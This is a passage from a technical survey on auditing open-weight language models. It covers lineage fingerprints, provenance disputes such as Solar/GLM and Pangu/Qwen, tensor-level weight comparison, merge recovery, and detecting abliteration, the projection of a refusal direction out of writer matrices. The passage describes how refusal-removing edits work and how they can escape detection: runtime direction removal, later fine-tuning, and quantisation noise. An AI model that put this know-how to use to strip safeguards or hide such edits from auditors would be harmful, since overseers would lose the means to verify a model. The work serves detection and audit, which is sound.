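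Similarity to the parent stayed above 0.98 for six fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, including Code Llama, and for nine pruned ones. It was at least 0.95 for a model merged from three others. Zhang and colleagues report that unrelated families typically score below 0.22, but in their larger test, with 36 related and 33 unrelated models, the precision at a threshold of 0.25 implies that 8 of the unrelated models scored above it. A threshold of 0.9 produced no false matches but missed 8 of the 36 related models.

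When Tang and colleagues ran AttnDiff, unrelated pairs scored 0.75 on average, and a threshold of 0.5 rejected only 28.6% of them. The CKA bias can't fully explain these high scores, because Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of CKA and got low scores for many unrelated models. The sentence pairs are a more likely cause, since Tang and colleagues built their own set, but neither paper establishes this. Until the cause is known, an auditor should test AttnDiff on a few dozen pairs of models known to be unrelated before using it.

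TrFP, the method that Tang and colleagues propose instead, measures how much each layer changes the residual stream. If h₀ is the vector that enters the first layer and hₗ the vector that enters layer l, the fingerprint records three numbers for each prompt and layer:

- the relative size of the layer's update, ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖ / ‖hₗ‖
- how much that relative size differs from the previous layer's
- the distance travelled since the start, ‖hₗ₊₁ − h₀‖

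All three depend only on lengths, so they don't change when the dimensions are reordered, and they can be compared between models of different widths. TrFP then subtracts each layer's average over all prompts, which would otherwise obscure the differences between prompts. The final score is the average cosine between the two models' triples at matching depths, over 200 prompts.

The score averaged 0.89 for related models and 0.25 for unrelated ones, and a threshold of 0.5 classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs correctly. The pairs come from only seven families, so they provide far fewer than 672 independent tests. The score was above 0.999 for Code Llama and five other fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, and at least 0.88 for pruned models. It averaged 0.88 for quantised models and 0.81 for merged ones. When Tang and colleagues trained two models specifically to lower the score, it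 stayed above 0.5 on the owner's secret prompts, which is a good reason for a hub to keep its prompts private.

The TrFP tests didn't include abliteration or fact edits. Both usually change a model far less than 500 billion tokens of training do, so TrFP would probably still find the parent. It also needs less than 0.3 MiB of storage per model, compared with 384 MiB for HuRef's invariants. A registry of TrFP records could preserve some evidence about an original model even after its publisher withdrew it.

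### Fingerprints from predicted tokens

*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares two models by the words each is most likely to produce next. It gives both models 250 fixed prompts, such as "The capital of France is", and lists each model's 20 most likely next tokens for each prompt. For each prompt, it divides the number of tokens on both lists by the number on either, then averages the results over all prompts. The main results take the lists from a layer near the end of the model, but the final output works slightly better, so the method might work on hosted models that return probabilities.

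The test covered 32 models from nine developers. Pairs in which one model was trained from the other averaged 0.39, and pairs with no documented relationship averaged 0.22. But three Pythia models, which EleutherAI trained separately on identical data, averaged 0.48. Two models may therefore score high because they learned from the same text, even if neither inherited weights from the other.

TokenPrint is better at producing a shortlist than at naming the parent. Wu and colleagues used it to rank 33 candidate parents for each of five models that DeepSeek had trained from known Qwen and Llama checkpoints. The true parent was in the top two every time but came first only once. That case was hard because the parent was a mathematics version of Qwen, and a guess based on the model's size and tokenizer would have picked the general version.

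Wu and colleagues also removed the true parent and its closest relatives from the list. In four of the five cases, the best remaining match then beat the runner-up by less than 1%, so a near tie at the top may mean that the parent isn't in the registry.

Heavy training can erase this kind of evidence. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which fingerprints hosted models from single-token answers, includes an NVIDIA model documented as a descendant of Llama 3.3. The model's answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama checkpoint. An auditor who trusted that match would have subtracted a Qwen model's weights instead of Llama 3.3's.

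### When the edit removes the fingerprint

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, build a lineage fingerprint from refusal. They summarise in one vector how a model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, and compare models by the cosine between their vectors. Between separately trained models, the cosine was always within about 0.03 of zero. The method assigned all 76 quantised, fine-tuned or merged derivatives in the test to the right one of six families. HuRef and REEF also got every case right in a smaller comparison.

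Abliteration attacks this fingerprint directly because it removes a direction that governs refusal. Xu and Sheng tested two copies of Llama 3 whose makers had disabled refusals, one of them openly by abliteration. The openly abliterated copy scored 0.47 and the other 0.50. Both scores are far above the score for unrelated models, so the method would still assign both copies to the right family at the rejection threshold of 0.2 that Xu and Sheng suggest.

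An edit that deletes one direction from the fingerprint can still leave some similarity to the original. If the edit only deleted that direction, and the direction had a cosine c with the fingerprint, the remaining similarity would be √(1 − c²), so a similarity of 0.47 corresponds to c = 0.88. On this simplified account, the edit removed most of the fingerprint, but the model's activations still differed between harmful and harmless requests in other ways. The formula gives only a rough idea because the edit also affects later layers in a real model.

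Xu and Sheng suggest that the drop could itself be evidence of safety tampering, but their own results make this doubtful. Merged models scored as low as 0.67 and ordinary fine-tunes as low as 0.68, while a pruned model scored 0.29 to 0.34 against other descendants of the same parent. A score of 0.5 is therefore lower than a typical merge produces, but pruning can lower the score further. Part of the drop could also come from a version mismatch, because both altered copies come from Llama 3, the base model listed is Llama 3.1, and Xu and Sheng don't state which one they compared the copies with.

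The refusal vector would be more informative alongside a fingerprint that doesn't depend on refusal. For example, a gate score near 1 and a refusal-vector score near 0.5 would suggest that the auditor has the right parent and that someone has changed how the model refuses. Fine-tuning on compliant answers might produce the same scores. Nobody seems to have tested the two fingerprints together on a large set of models.

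### Fingerprints made to break

The better a lineage fingerprint survives edits, the less it can reveal about them. If someone changes one fact in a model and this completely replaces the likely tokens for one of TokenPrint's 250 prompts, the similarity to the original falls by 1/250, or 0.004. Harmless 8-bit quantisation lowered it by 0.08 in Wu and colleagues' test, twenty times as much. With 4-bit quantisation, one model's similarity to its original was 0.82, about the same as the 0.81 between a Qwen base model and its instruction-tuned version. A match at this level identifies a model's family but doesn't show whether the copy has been edited.

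To check for changes, an auditor needs a fragile fingerprint, which is designed to break when anyone alters the model. A file hash breaks with any change to the file, so an auditor who has the files needs nothing more elaborate. Other fragile fingerprints could be most useful for hosted models, where the auditor can send queries but has no file to hash.

Sensitive-sample fingerprinting, first developed for image classifiers, detects changes to a hosted model using specially chosen inputs. A small change ΔW to a model's weights shifts its output on input x by approximately J(x)·ΔW, where J(x) is the derivative of the output with respect to the weights. Someone with the original model searches for inputs with a large J(x) and records the original's outputs on them. Later the auditor sends the same inputs to the hosted model. If the outputs differ, the model has changed.

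A large derivative isn't enough to detect a closed-form edit, because the input also has to activate the part of the model that changed. A rank-one edit adds u vᵀ to a matrix, so for an incoming vector h it changes the matrix's output by u(v·h), which is zero when h is perpendicular to v. A good fact edit makes v·h large for the edited subject and small for everything else, so a set of samples could easily miss it. Abliteration should be easier to detect, since it changes a matrix's output whenever that output would have had a component along the removed direction.

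Language models add two difficulties. If a service returns only text, the auditor can't see small changes in probability unless they alter the chosen word, so the auditor would want inputs where two words are almost tied. Different hardware, rounding or quantisation can also shift the probabilities a little without any edit, and any tolerance the auditor allows for these shifts can let a small edit pass.

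The identity check in *One Token Is Enough* gives an idea of how large the allowance can be. It compares a hosted model's distribution of single-token answers with a reference and has an error rate of 7.3% at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common. That test only has to tell 165 different hosted models apart, which is much easier than telling a model from a copy with one altered fact.

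A fragile watermark works on the same principle, but the publisher puts a pattern into the weights before release, and later edits disturb it. It can't help with models that are already public, and for new releases a signature protects every weight with less effort. Most recent research has instead studied signals that survive fine-tuning, merging, pruning or quantisation. *modelDNA* (2026), a tool for checking lineage, counts at least ten such papers from 2024 to 2026.

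### Public disputes over a model's origin

On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the Korean company Sionic AI, publicly claimed that Solar Open 100B, a model by the rival company Upstage, came from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage had presented Solar as its own work. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko's evidence was a 96.8% similarity between the two models' LayerNorm weights, the per-dimension multipliers that rescale the residual stream before each part of a layer.

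The statistic was a cosine, which was misleading because LayerNorm weights are nearly all positive. For example, the vectors (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine of 0.99, although one rises where the other falls. Subtracting each vector's mean before taking the cosine gives the ordinary correlation, which here is −1.

Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, made this objection. Digital Today reports that he called the similarity a statistical illusion, said Upstage had trained Solar from scratch, and pointed out that LayerNorm makes up about 0.0004% of the model. Upstage also held an on-site verification meeting.

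Ko's own company, Sionic AI, then redid the analysis in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. The average cosine between Solar and GLM is 0.95 for matching layers, but it is still 0.94 for layers at different depths. After subtracting the means, the correlation is about 0.01. The new analysis also includes two comparisons that the accusation needed but lacked. INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of GLM, has a correlation of about 1.0 with GLM. Microsoft's unrelated Phi-3.5-MoE has a cosine of 0.99 with GLM, higher than Solar's, but a correlation of only 0.02. Sionic AI concludes that LayerNorm alone can't establish where a model came from, so the low correlation doesn't prove Solar's independence either.

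In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, a dispute that was never clearly resolved. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, computed the standard deviation of the weights in each attention matrix, layer by layer, and correlated the resulting curves between models. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most other pairs were between 0.3 and 0.7.

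This statistic avoids the mistake in the Solar case, since a correlation removes the mean. It also gave correct results for several known descendants, including one that Alibaba had converted from an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, the kind of conversion HonestAGI suspected at Huawei. But it reduces each matrix of millions of weights to one number and never checks whether individual weights match. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so a shared training method might account for much of a high score. The main comparison had only twelve models, too few to estimate how often an unrelated pair would reach 0.927. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) found that a statistic abbreviated PDF, probably this one, gives high scores to models of independent origin, whereas HuRef gives them scores near zero.

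Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The accusers had also found a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code, as Zhang (2025) reported for TMTPost. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that Huawei acknowledged drawing on other open-source code. Shared code would explain the notice even if the models had no weights in common.

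A direct comparison of weights might not have cleared Huawei either. Training on 500 billion tokens lowered Code Llama's cosine with its parent to 0.53, and Yoon and colleagues cite Huawei's figure of 13 trillion tokens for Pangu, 26 times as many. A low cosine would therefore not have ruled out copying, though a high one would have been strong evidence of it. The accusers' repository later disappeared, and *modelDNA* notes that no neutral party could repeat the calculations.

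For that reason *modelDNA* treats a false accusation as the worst error a lineage tool can make. It shows the scores of unrelated models next to every result and leaves unclear cases undecided. An auditor looking for closed-form edits has an easier task than HonestAGI had, because subtracting one model's weights from the other's quickly exposes a wrong parent. If two unrelated matrices have the same Frobenius norm, the norm of their difference is about 1.4 times as large. Removing a typical direction from a matrix with 4,096 output dimensions leaves a difference with only about 1/64 of the matrix's norm.

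## Comparing the candidate with the original tensor by tensor

Once the auditor has an authentic copy of the right parent, they can compare each of its tensors with the matching one in the candidate. This produces a tensor map, which lists the changed tensors, the size of each change and where it is in the model. The comparison doesn't require running either model, so the auditor needs only an ordinary processor and enough disk space for both checkpoints.

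### Making the map

The auditor first matches tensors by name and shape. *BrainSurgery* (2026), a paper about a tool for rewriting checkpoints, includes a short script that lists the tensors found in only one of the two models, then checks the shared ones for differences in shape, number format and values. In safetensors, a common format for weights, each file starts with a header that gives every tensor's name, number format, shape and position, so an auditor can do the matching after downloading only a few kilobytes.

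Tensor names can differ for harmless reasons. In *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, one upload used tensor names from an older version of the software, and renaming ten tensors fixed the mismatch. If a tensor has no counterpart, the auditor can look for an unmatched tensor in the other model with the same shape and nearly the same values.

The second step is to bring both checkpoints to one number format. If the formats differ, the auditor rounds the original to the candidate's format and marks every tensor that is now bit-identical. Those tensors can't contain an edit. For the rest, the auditor converts both sides to 32-bit floating point, since adding up millions of squares in 16 bits is inaccurate, and computes the relative size of the change:

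‖W_candidate − W_original‖ / ‖W_original‖

Here ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If a tensor contains only the weights 3 and 4, and someone changes the 4 to 4.05, the relative change is 0.05/5, or 0.01.

Another useful measure is the share of entries in each tensor that changed. *TopoTuner* (2026) compared three models before and after full fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. In the Qwen model, 15% of the weights changed by more than a millionth, compared with 28% for Llama and 31% for Mistral. The share can also vary within one model. In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), 81% of the embedding values stayed bit-identical after fine-tuning, compared with only 6–7% of the values in the three layers listed. The embedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so the unchanged values probably belong mostly to tokens that were rare or absent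 in the fine-tuning data.

Finally, the auditor arranges the results by layer and by type of matrix.

### How large a change to expect

*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) compared eight pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions. The average relative change ranged from 0.006 for a Mistral model to 0.156 for the smallest Llama 3.2. Almost every tensor changed, including all 291 in Llama 3.1 8B and all but two small bias vectors among the 339 in Qwen2.5-7B. Versions of Qwen2.5 with long further training on code or mathematics had changed much more, by 0.3 or above.

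Removing an average direction from a Gemma 4 12B matrix, which has 3,840 output dimensions, gives a relative change of 1/√3,840, or 0.016. The five abliterated versions with the cleanest single-direction changes in *Gemma 4 12B Unified* had average relative changes between 0.011 and 0.035 across their changed tensors. These values are well inside Wang's range for ordinary instruction tuning, so the size of a change doesn't distinguish abliteration from instruction tuning. It is more informative to find that almost all the other tensors are exactly unchanged. One of the five, by the uploader huihui, changed the two writer matrices in each of layers 18 to 23 by about 2% each and left the other 654 of the model's 666 tensors unchanged.

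### Why a narrow map is not proof

A directional projection often changes only writer matrices in a band of layers, which is the pattern in the huihui map. But LoRA could produce the same map. According to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, the company's LoRA library has default targets for common models, such as the query and value projections, and lets the user name others. The *PEFT documentation* also lists a setting that restricts training to chosen layers. A user who selected the attention output and down-projection in layers 18 to 23 would change the same 12 tensors.

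A LoRA that targets only writer matrices would be unusual. The default targets don't include them, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* repeats advice to train all the weight matrices because attention-only LoRA performs worse. A narrow band of changed writer matrices therefore favours a projection over a LoRA, though nobody seems to have counted how often LoRA users pick those targets. SVD tests on ΔW can help distinguish the two.

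Changes to many tensors don't rule out a closed-form edit either. In the same 12B comparison, a tool that its maker calls a null-space abliterator changed 329 tensors across all 48 layers. Another uploader used an undisclosed method and changed 620 of the 666 tensors.

The embeddings and the output layer can help distinguish LoRA from full fine-tuning. In the reinforcement-learning runs described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA left both bit-identical, while full fine-tuning changed both. LoRA's total change was also about a seventh as large. A change in these layers doesn't rule out LoRA, though, because Hugging Face's library lets users fully train selected layers, such as the output layer, alongside a LoRA.

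### Twenty-three versions of Gemma 4 E4B

Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B*, a hobbyist comparison, sorted 23 altered models by which types of tensor had changed. The hobbyist chose the models by popularity and recency, and they fall into six families.

| Family | Versions | Changed tensors | Types changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output only | 3 | 21–29 | 1 |
| Attention output and MLP down-projection | 10 | 34–84 | 2 |
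| Same two, plus query and key projections | 1 | 89 | 4 |
| MLP and per-layer gates, no attention | 1 | 152 | 4 |
| Fine-tunes | 4 | 294 | 7 |
| "Brute-force" | 4 | 345–381 | 12 |

The complete model has 719 tensors, so even the heaviest edit left almost half of them unchanged. The weight analysis took 52 minutes of CPU time, a little over two minutes per version, while the behavioural tests took about 41 hours on a GPU. At the weight analysis's rate, one computer could compare about 600 models of this size a day, excluding download time.

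The four versions with 294 changed tensors look more like LoRA fine-tunes than the full fine-tunes Abliterlitics calls them. In each, seven types of tensor changed in all 42 layers, which accounts for all 294, so nothing outside the layers changed, not even the embeddings. *Gemma 4 E4B — Opus reasoning distill*, the card for a LoRA trained on the same original, lists seven types of matrix as the LoRA's targets. Featherless' *Gemma 4 E4B Claude 4.6 Opus Reasoning Distilled*, a hosting page for what appears to be one of the four, says the version's maker used QLoRA, which trains a LoRA on top of a 4-bit copy of the model. The same tensors probably changed in all four versions because their makers used similar software settings.

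That footprint also hides an abliteration. Abliterlitics describes one of the four, Deckard, as an abliterated model that someone then fine-tuned for role-play. The fine-tuning changed all the writer matrices, so Deckard has the same map as versions without abliteration. This can happen even if the uploader doesn't intend to conceal anything.

The map should record how much each tensor changed as well as which ones changed, as two of the brute-force versions show. SDFT and Obliteratus differed from the original in the same 381 tensors, but the average change in Obliteratus was 7.5 times as large. SDFT refused harmful requests as often as the original did, while Obliteratus refused far fewer and lost much of its reasoning ability. Most of the 381 tensors in Obliteratus barely changed and a few changed enormously, which the average doesn't show. Plotting the sizes would make those few obvious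 to an auditor, who might otherwise conclude from the count that the edit was spread over half the model.

The comparison also exposed duplicates. Two uploads, by Infinimind and TrevorJS, were bit-identical, and Infinimind credits TrevorJS. Two others had a cosine of 0.99999 across 345 tensors, with no attribution between them. A hub that stored tensor hashes for known edited models could immediately identify a re-upload under a new name. The hashes wouldn't match a new run of the same method, though. In the 12B comparison, the weight differences of the ten abliterated versions had cosines near zero with one another, even where the makers had used related tools.

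The hobbyist could read the uploaders' labels while sorting the edits into families, so the families show what public edits look like but don't provide an error rate for recognising an unlabelled edit.

### Changes from formats and packaging

Rounding is the most common harmless change, and the auditor has already accounted for it if both checkpoints are in the same number format. Rounding 32-bit weights to bfloat16 produces a relative change of roughly 0.0017 in every matrix, about a tenth of the change that removing an average direction from a Gemma 4 12B matrix would produce. Converting bfloat16 to float16 changes only weights within about 0.000008 of zero, but most tensors may contain some of these weights and so count as changed, even though the differences are negligible.

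If the auditor skips that step, a light fine-tune can be mistaken for a format conversion. *modelDNA* classed Nous-Hermes-Llama-2-7B, a real fine-tune, as a quantised copy because its weights had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with Llama 2's and were in a different number format. The tool identified the right parent but could not distinguish a tiny amount of training from rounding.

Rounding can also erase most of an intended change. Two uploads in *Gemma 4 12B Unified* came from rank-2 LoRAs that their maker had merged into bfloat16 weights. The average relative changes were 0.05% and 0.09%, but neighbouring bfloat16 values differ by up to 0.8%, so most weights rounded back to their old values. Some small weights did change, because bfloat16 values are closer together near zero. The map still showed changes in all 211 tensors that the LoRAs had targeted, and in no others. An auditor can therefore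 detect a LoRA from tiny changes in a regular set of tensors, even when the merged model behaves almost like the original.

Quantisation produces much larger differences. *modelDNA* measured a cosine of 0.998 between a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B and its original. For matrices of equal norm, this corresponds to a relative change of √(2 − 2 × 0.998), or about 0.06. That is about four times the change from removing an average direction from a matrix with 4,096 output dimensions. 4-bit quantisation and light fine-tuning leave weights in the same range of similarity to the original. The auditor can recognise quantised weights even after conversion back to 16 bits, because in the simpler 4-bit formats each block contains at most 16 distinct values.

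The number format can also determine where a real change appears. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes small LoRA updates to two releases of the same model. In the bfloat16 release, the shared experts, a group of MLP matrices, accounted for 43% of the squared change. The other release stored those matrices in 4 bits, and an update of that size left them unchanged. An auditor who saw only the 4-bit release might conclude that nobody had trained them.

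Pruning is easy to spot because the pruned entries are all zero in the candidate. The simplest form leaves the other entries unchanged, although some methods adjust them to compensate. The change is usually much larger than that from a projection. If the weights follow a normal distribution, zeroing the half with the smallest magnitudes gives a relative change of about 0.27.

Harmless reordering can happen during conversion too. The program that converts Llama-type models to GGUF reorders the rows of the query and key matrices, and the auditor has to undo this before subtracting. Rescaling can also be harmless. A transformer multiplies each dimension by a normalisation weight before applying the attention matrices, so doubling that weight and halving the matching column of each attention matrix cancel out. Wang's random rescaling left cosines between 0.94 and 0.97 but made the relative change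 7 to 23 times as large. To check for rescaling, the auditor can multiply each column by its normalisation weight in both models and compare the products.

Missing and duplicated tensors usually come from the software that saved the model. Seven of the 23 Gemma uploads had 665 tensors, 54 fewer than the original. The missing tensors were three from each of the last 18 layers, which reuse keys and values from earlier layers. Abliterlitics restored them from the original without loss. In the 12B comparison, one file was about 2 GB too large because it contained a second copy of the embedding matrix, saved under the name of the output layer. The copies were byte-identical, and the original model uses one matrix for both the embedding and the output layer. If the copies had differed, the auditor would have had to treat the second as a possible edit to the output layer and check which one the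 software loads.

### Merges and task arithmetic

A merge is a closed-form edit whose map can look just like that of a fine-tune. The simplest merge averages two models, A and B:

W = αW_A + (1 − α)W_B

If both come from the same original W₀, their differences from it are called task vectors, τ_A = W_A − W₀ and τ_B = W_B − W₀. Task arithmetic adds them to the original with any coefficients, which can also be negative:

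W = W₀ + λ_Aτ_A + λ_Bτ_B

The survey *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024) gives both forms. They agree when λ_A and λ_B add up to 1, because W₀ then cancels out.

An auditor who has the original and both ingredients can recover the coefficients by regression. Suppose a tensor has three weights and that, in thousandths, τ_A is (2, 0, 1), τ_B is (0, 2, 1) and the candidate's ΔW is (1.2, 0.8, 1.0). Least squares looks for the λ_A and λ_B that bring λ_Aτ_A + λ_Bτ_B closest to ΔW. It needs the dot products τ_A·τ_A = 5, τ_B·τ_B = 5, τ_A·τ_B = 1, τ_A·ΔW = 3.4 and τ_B·ΔW = 2.6, which give two equations:

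5λ_A + λ_B = 3.4

λ_A + 5λ_B = 2.6

The solution is λ_A = 0.6 and λ_B = 0.4. These values reproduce ΔW exactly and add up to 1, so the candidate is a 60:40 average. A real matrix gives millions of equations for only two unknowns, so an exact fit by chance is practically impossible.

Subtracting the original first makes the regression much more reliable. The full weights of two fine-tunes of the same model typically have a cosine above 0.99, so a regression on them can barely tell the fine-tunes apart and returns noise. Subtraction leaves the task vectors, which are nearly perpendicular for separate training runs, according to *modelDNA*, and this makes the coefficients easy to determine.

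The same regression works for several other merging methods. SLERP moves along an arc between two models, but when their cosine similarity is 0.99, an equal-weight SLERP has coefficients of 0.501, close to the 0.5 of a plain average. TIES drops conflicting changes, and DARE drops random ones. Both leave an error in the fit but don't systematically shift the coefficients.

*modelDNA* tested this on merges with published recipes. For NeuralPipe, a SLERP merge of two Mistral fine-tunes, the ratio varied by layer, and the values recovered for the attention matrices correlated with the published curve at 0.999. The two source models had nearly identical MLP matrices in the first layer, so the ratio for those matrices could not be determined. For Monarch-7B, a DARE-TIES merge of three models in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the recovered proportions were 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. Merges like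 NeuralPipe are a good reason to fit each tensor separately, because a single fit for the whole model would average the varying ratios. *Darwin Family* (2026) describes a merging method that chooses a different ratio for every tensor.

Adding another model to a regression always improves the fit a little, so good coefficients don't prove a merge. *modelDNA* therefore measures how much of the best single candidate's error the mixture removes. An exact merge scores near 100%, a merge that was later fine-tuned about 40%, and a sibling model that isn't a merge about 25%. The tool requires 30% to report a merge. Monarch scored 22%, partly because the task vectors of two of its merged models had a correlation of 0.987. The tool therefore labeled the result ambiguous, even though the estimated proportions were right.

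If an ingredient is missing from the list, the regression still returns coefficients, but they can be wrong. In the small example, an auditor who knew only model A would get λ_A = 3.4/5 = 0.68 instead of 0.6, because A's task vector overlaps with B's and the regression attributes part of B's contribution to A. A quarter of the squared size of ΔW would remain unexplained. The same thing happened with AlphaMonarch, a descendant of Monarch. With only earlier ancestors on the list, one grandparent got a coefficient of 0.44, which reflected shared ancestry rather than a merge recipe. With Monarch on the list, Monarch got a coefficient of 1.000 and the two decoys got almost nothing.

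When the auditor knows none of the ingredients, ΔW usually looks like the result of ordinary training, but the auditor can still establish some of the model's history. *Witness Overlap* (2026) uses other members of a model family to decide which of two checkpoints came first, and it almost always placed TIES and SLERP merges after the model at the root of the family. The auditor can also search for ingredients by similarity. In *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026), a merged model was closer to each of its two ingredients than they were to each other. A registry of popular fine-tunes would make this search practical, but it would not include private ingredients.

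If the fit succeeds, the auditor can subtract the fitted combination from the candidate, which leaves any edit that someone made after the merge. This won't reveal an edit inherited from an ingredient, because the fitted combination already includes it. If model A in the 60:40 example had been abliterated, the candidate would contain 60% of that edit and the regression would still fit perfectly. To find inherited edits, the auditor has to make a separate tensor map for each ingredient.

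## Recognising a direction that has been projected out

If the tensor map shows changes only in writer matrices, someone may have projected out a direction, but a LoRA can produce the same map. To tell the two apart, the auditor has to examine the values in the changed matrices. A projection leaves a weight difference with a specific form, and an auditor who has the original weights can check for that form almost exactly.

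### The trace in one matrix

Let W be a writer matrix from the original, with one row for each dimension of the residual stream. For an incoming vector h, the matrix adds Wh to the stream. A directional projection replaces W with

W' = (I − α r rᵀ) W

where I is the identity matrix, r is a vector of length 1 that gives the direction, and α is the strength of the edit. With α = 1, the new matrix can't output anything along r. With α = 0.5, it outputs half as much along r as before. Its output in directions perpendicular to r stays the same in both cases.

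Yamaguchi and colleagues note that removing r from the residual stream while the model runs has the same effect as editing the weights. A hosting service could do this with the publisher's own files, and comparing the weights would show no difference.

If the edit is in the weights, subtracting the original gives

ΔW = W' − W = −α r (rᵀW)

The product rᵀW is a single row that gives the amount the original W writes along r for each input. ΔW is therefore a column times a row, so it has rank one. Its left singular vector is r, up to sign, and its right singular vector is proportional to rᵀW. If someone projected the same r out of twenty matrices, the auditor will find the same left singular vector in all twenty differences.

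For example, let W have rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and let r = (0.6, 0.8). Then rᵀW = 0.6 × (2, 1) + 0.8 × (1, 3) = (2, 3). Full removal subtracts 0.6 × (2, 3) from the first row and 0.8 × (2, 3) from the second, which leaves the rows (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.6). One of the new matrix's two singular values is zero because its outputs have no component along r.

Half removal subtracts half as much and leaves the rows (1.4, 0.1) and (0.2, 1.8). This matrix isn't singular. Its singular values are 1.85 and 1.35, compared with 3.62 and 1.38 for the original, so the smaller one has barely changed. Checking for a zero singular value can therefore detect only full removal.

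Even full removal of r doesn't always produce a zero singular value. A matrix with fewer inputs than outputs, such as a small expert matrix in some mixture-of-experts models, can write along only some directions to begin with, so removing r usually leaves all its singular values above zero. An auditor who has the original weights doesn't need this test, because ΔW shows partial and full removal equally well.

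### How large the change is and how clean it looks

For any full set of perpendicular directions, the squared lengths of the rows rᵀW add up to ‖W‖², the sum of the squared entries of W. In the example, r accounts for 2² + 3² = 13 and the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) accounts for 2, which gives the total of 15. With d output dimensions, an average direction accounts for 1/d of the total, so removing it changes the matrix by 1/√d of its norm. For d = 4,096, this is the 1/64, or 1.6%, given earlier.

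How much ordinary training changes the weights depends heavily on the stage. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured this change across the released stages of several models. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, moved the weights by about 15% of their norm. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, moved them by only about 0.01% to 0.1%.

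In practice the measured ΔW is never exactly rank one, because rounding to bfloat16 adds the error of about 0.17% mentioned earlier.

Rounding errors spread over thousands of rank-one parts, so they add almost nothing to the largest part but count fully in the total. For an average direction at d = 4,096, the rank-one energy (the largest part's share of the total) is therefore about

0.0156² / (0.0156² + 0.0017²) ≈ 0.99

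The five cleanest abliterations of Gemma 4 12B changed their matrices by 1.1% to 3.5% on average, and the same calculation gives energies of 0.977 to 0.998 for that range. Float16 rounding errors are an eighth as large, so the energy should be above 0.999. Very weak edits are harder to detect. A projection at a tenth of full strength would change the matrix by about 0.16%, roughly as much as rounding does, and its energy would fall to 0.5 or less.

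Quantisation lowers this number much more. The 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B described earlier differed from its original by about 6%. Errors of that size would lower the energy of the same full-strength projection from 0.99 to about 0.06, far below any threshold an auditor would use.

The projection should still be visible in the individual singular values. If the quantisation errors behave like random noise, their largest singular value is about 2/√d of their norm, or 0.0019 in units of ‖W‖. The projection's singular value is 0.0156, eight times as large. If the candidate is quantised, the auditor should therefore check whether the first singular value is much larger than the second. Real quantisation errors aren't fully random, so the auditor should also quantise the original in the same way and look at its singular values.

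Subtracting the wrong release also mixes other changes into ΔW. The energy barely changes if the reference differs from the true parent by a DPO stage of 0.1%, but it falls to about 0.01 if they differ by a fine-tuning stage of 15% spread over many directions.

In Hurtado's test with the wrong Qwen3 release, the energy fell only to 0.77, which implies that instruction tuning had changed those matrices about half as much as the abliteration had (√(0.23/0.77) = 0.55). Other developers tune their models more heavily, so the same mistake could hide the edit in those models. Fine-tuning a model after abliterating it dilutes the trace in the same way.

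### Why one matrix is not enough

Hurtado averaged the rank-one energy over the middle layers and set a threshold of 0.5. This caught 90% of the checkpoints without working refusals but also flagged 22% of the harmless ones, which is partly why Hurtado combines the energy with a measurement of activations.

A formula and a training run can produce exactly the same matrix, so no calculation on a single rank-one ΔW can establish which of them produced it. A LoRA trains two thin matrices, which at rank one are a column b and a row a. If training happened to arrive at b = r and a row proportional to −rᵀW, the result would be a projection.

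People train rank-one LoRAs, at least in research. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) compares rank-one adapters that each change one MLP matrix with ones that change all 252 linear modules of Qwen3-8B.

Finding one dominant output direction is weak evidence of a closed-form edit, because trained adapters can also act along a single direction. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined the vectors that LoRAs added to a model at 40 tokens, half from the training data and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For all but one of the tasks shown, nearly every pair of vectors pointed in the same direction or in exactly opposite directions.

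Full fine-tuning can also produce a rank-one change if the data are narrow enough. For a single input vector v, the gradient of a weight matrix is a column vector times vᵀ. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) shows that any number of training steps on that input therefore adds up to a rank-one change.

More varied data spread the change out. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, examined three full fine-tunes of a small Gemma model. In the median layer, the 16 largest components of the change to the MLP's output matrix held only 15% to 19% of the squared change, so the rank-one energy was at most 0.19. But Hurtado reports that the energy stayed high in six full fine-tunes of Qwen models, even as they lost their refusals. Low energy is therefore good evidence against a simple projection in an unquantised candidate, but high energy has several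 possible explanations.

### Comparing the change with the original and with other matrices

A projection differs from most rank-one changes because its right factor is determined by the original weights and the direction removed. To test for a projection, the auditor takes the top left singular vector u of ΔW and computes two rows, uᵀW from the original and uᵀΔW from the difference. For a projection, the second row is −α times the first, where α is the fraction of the direction removed. Their cosine is therefore −1, and the length of the second row divided by that of the first gives α.

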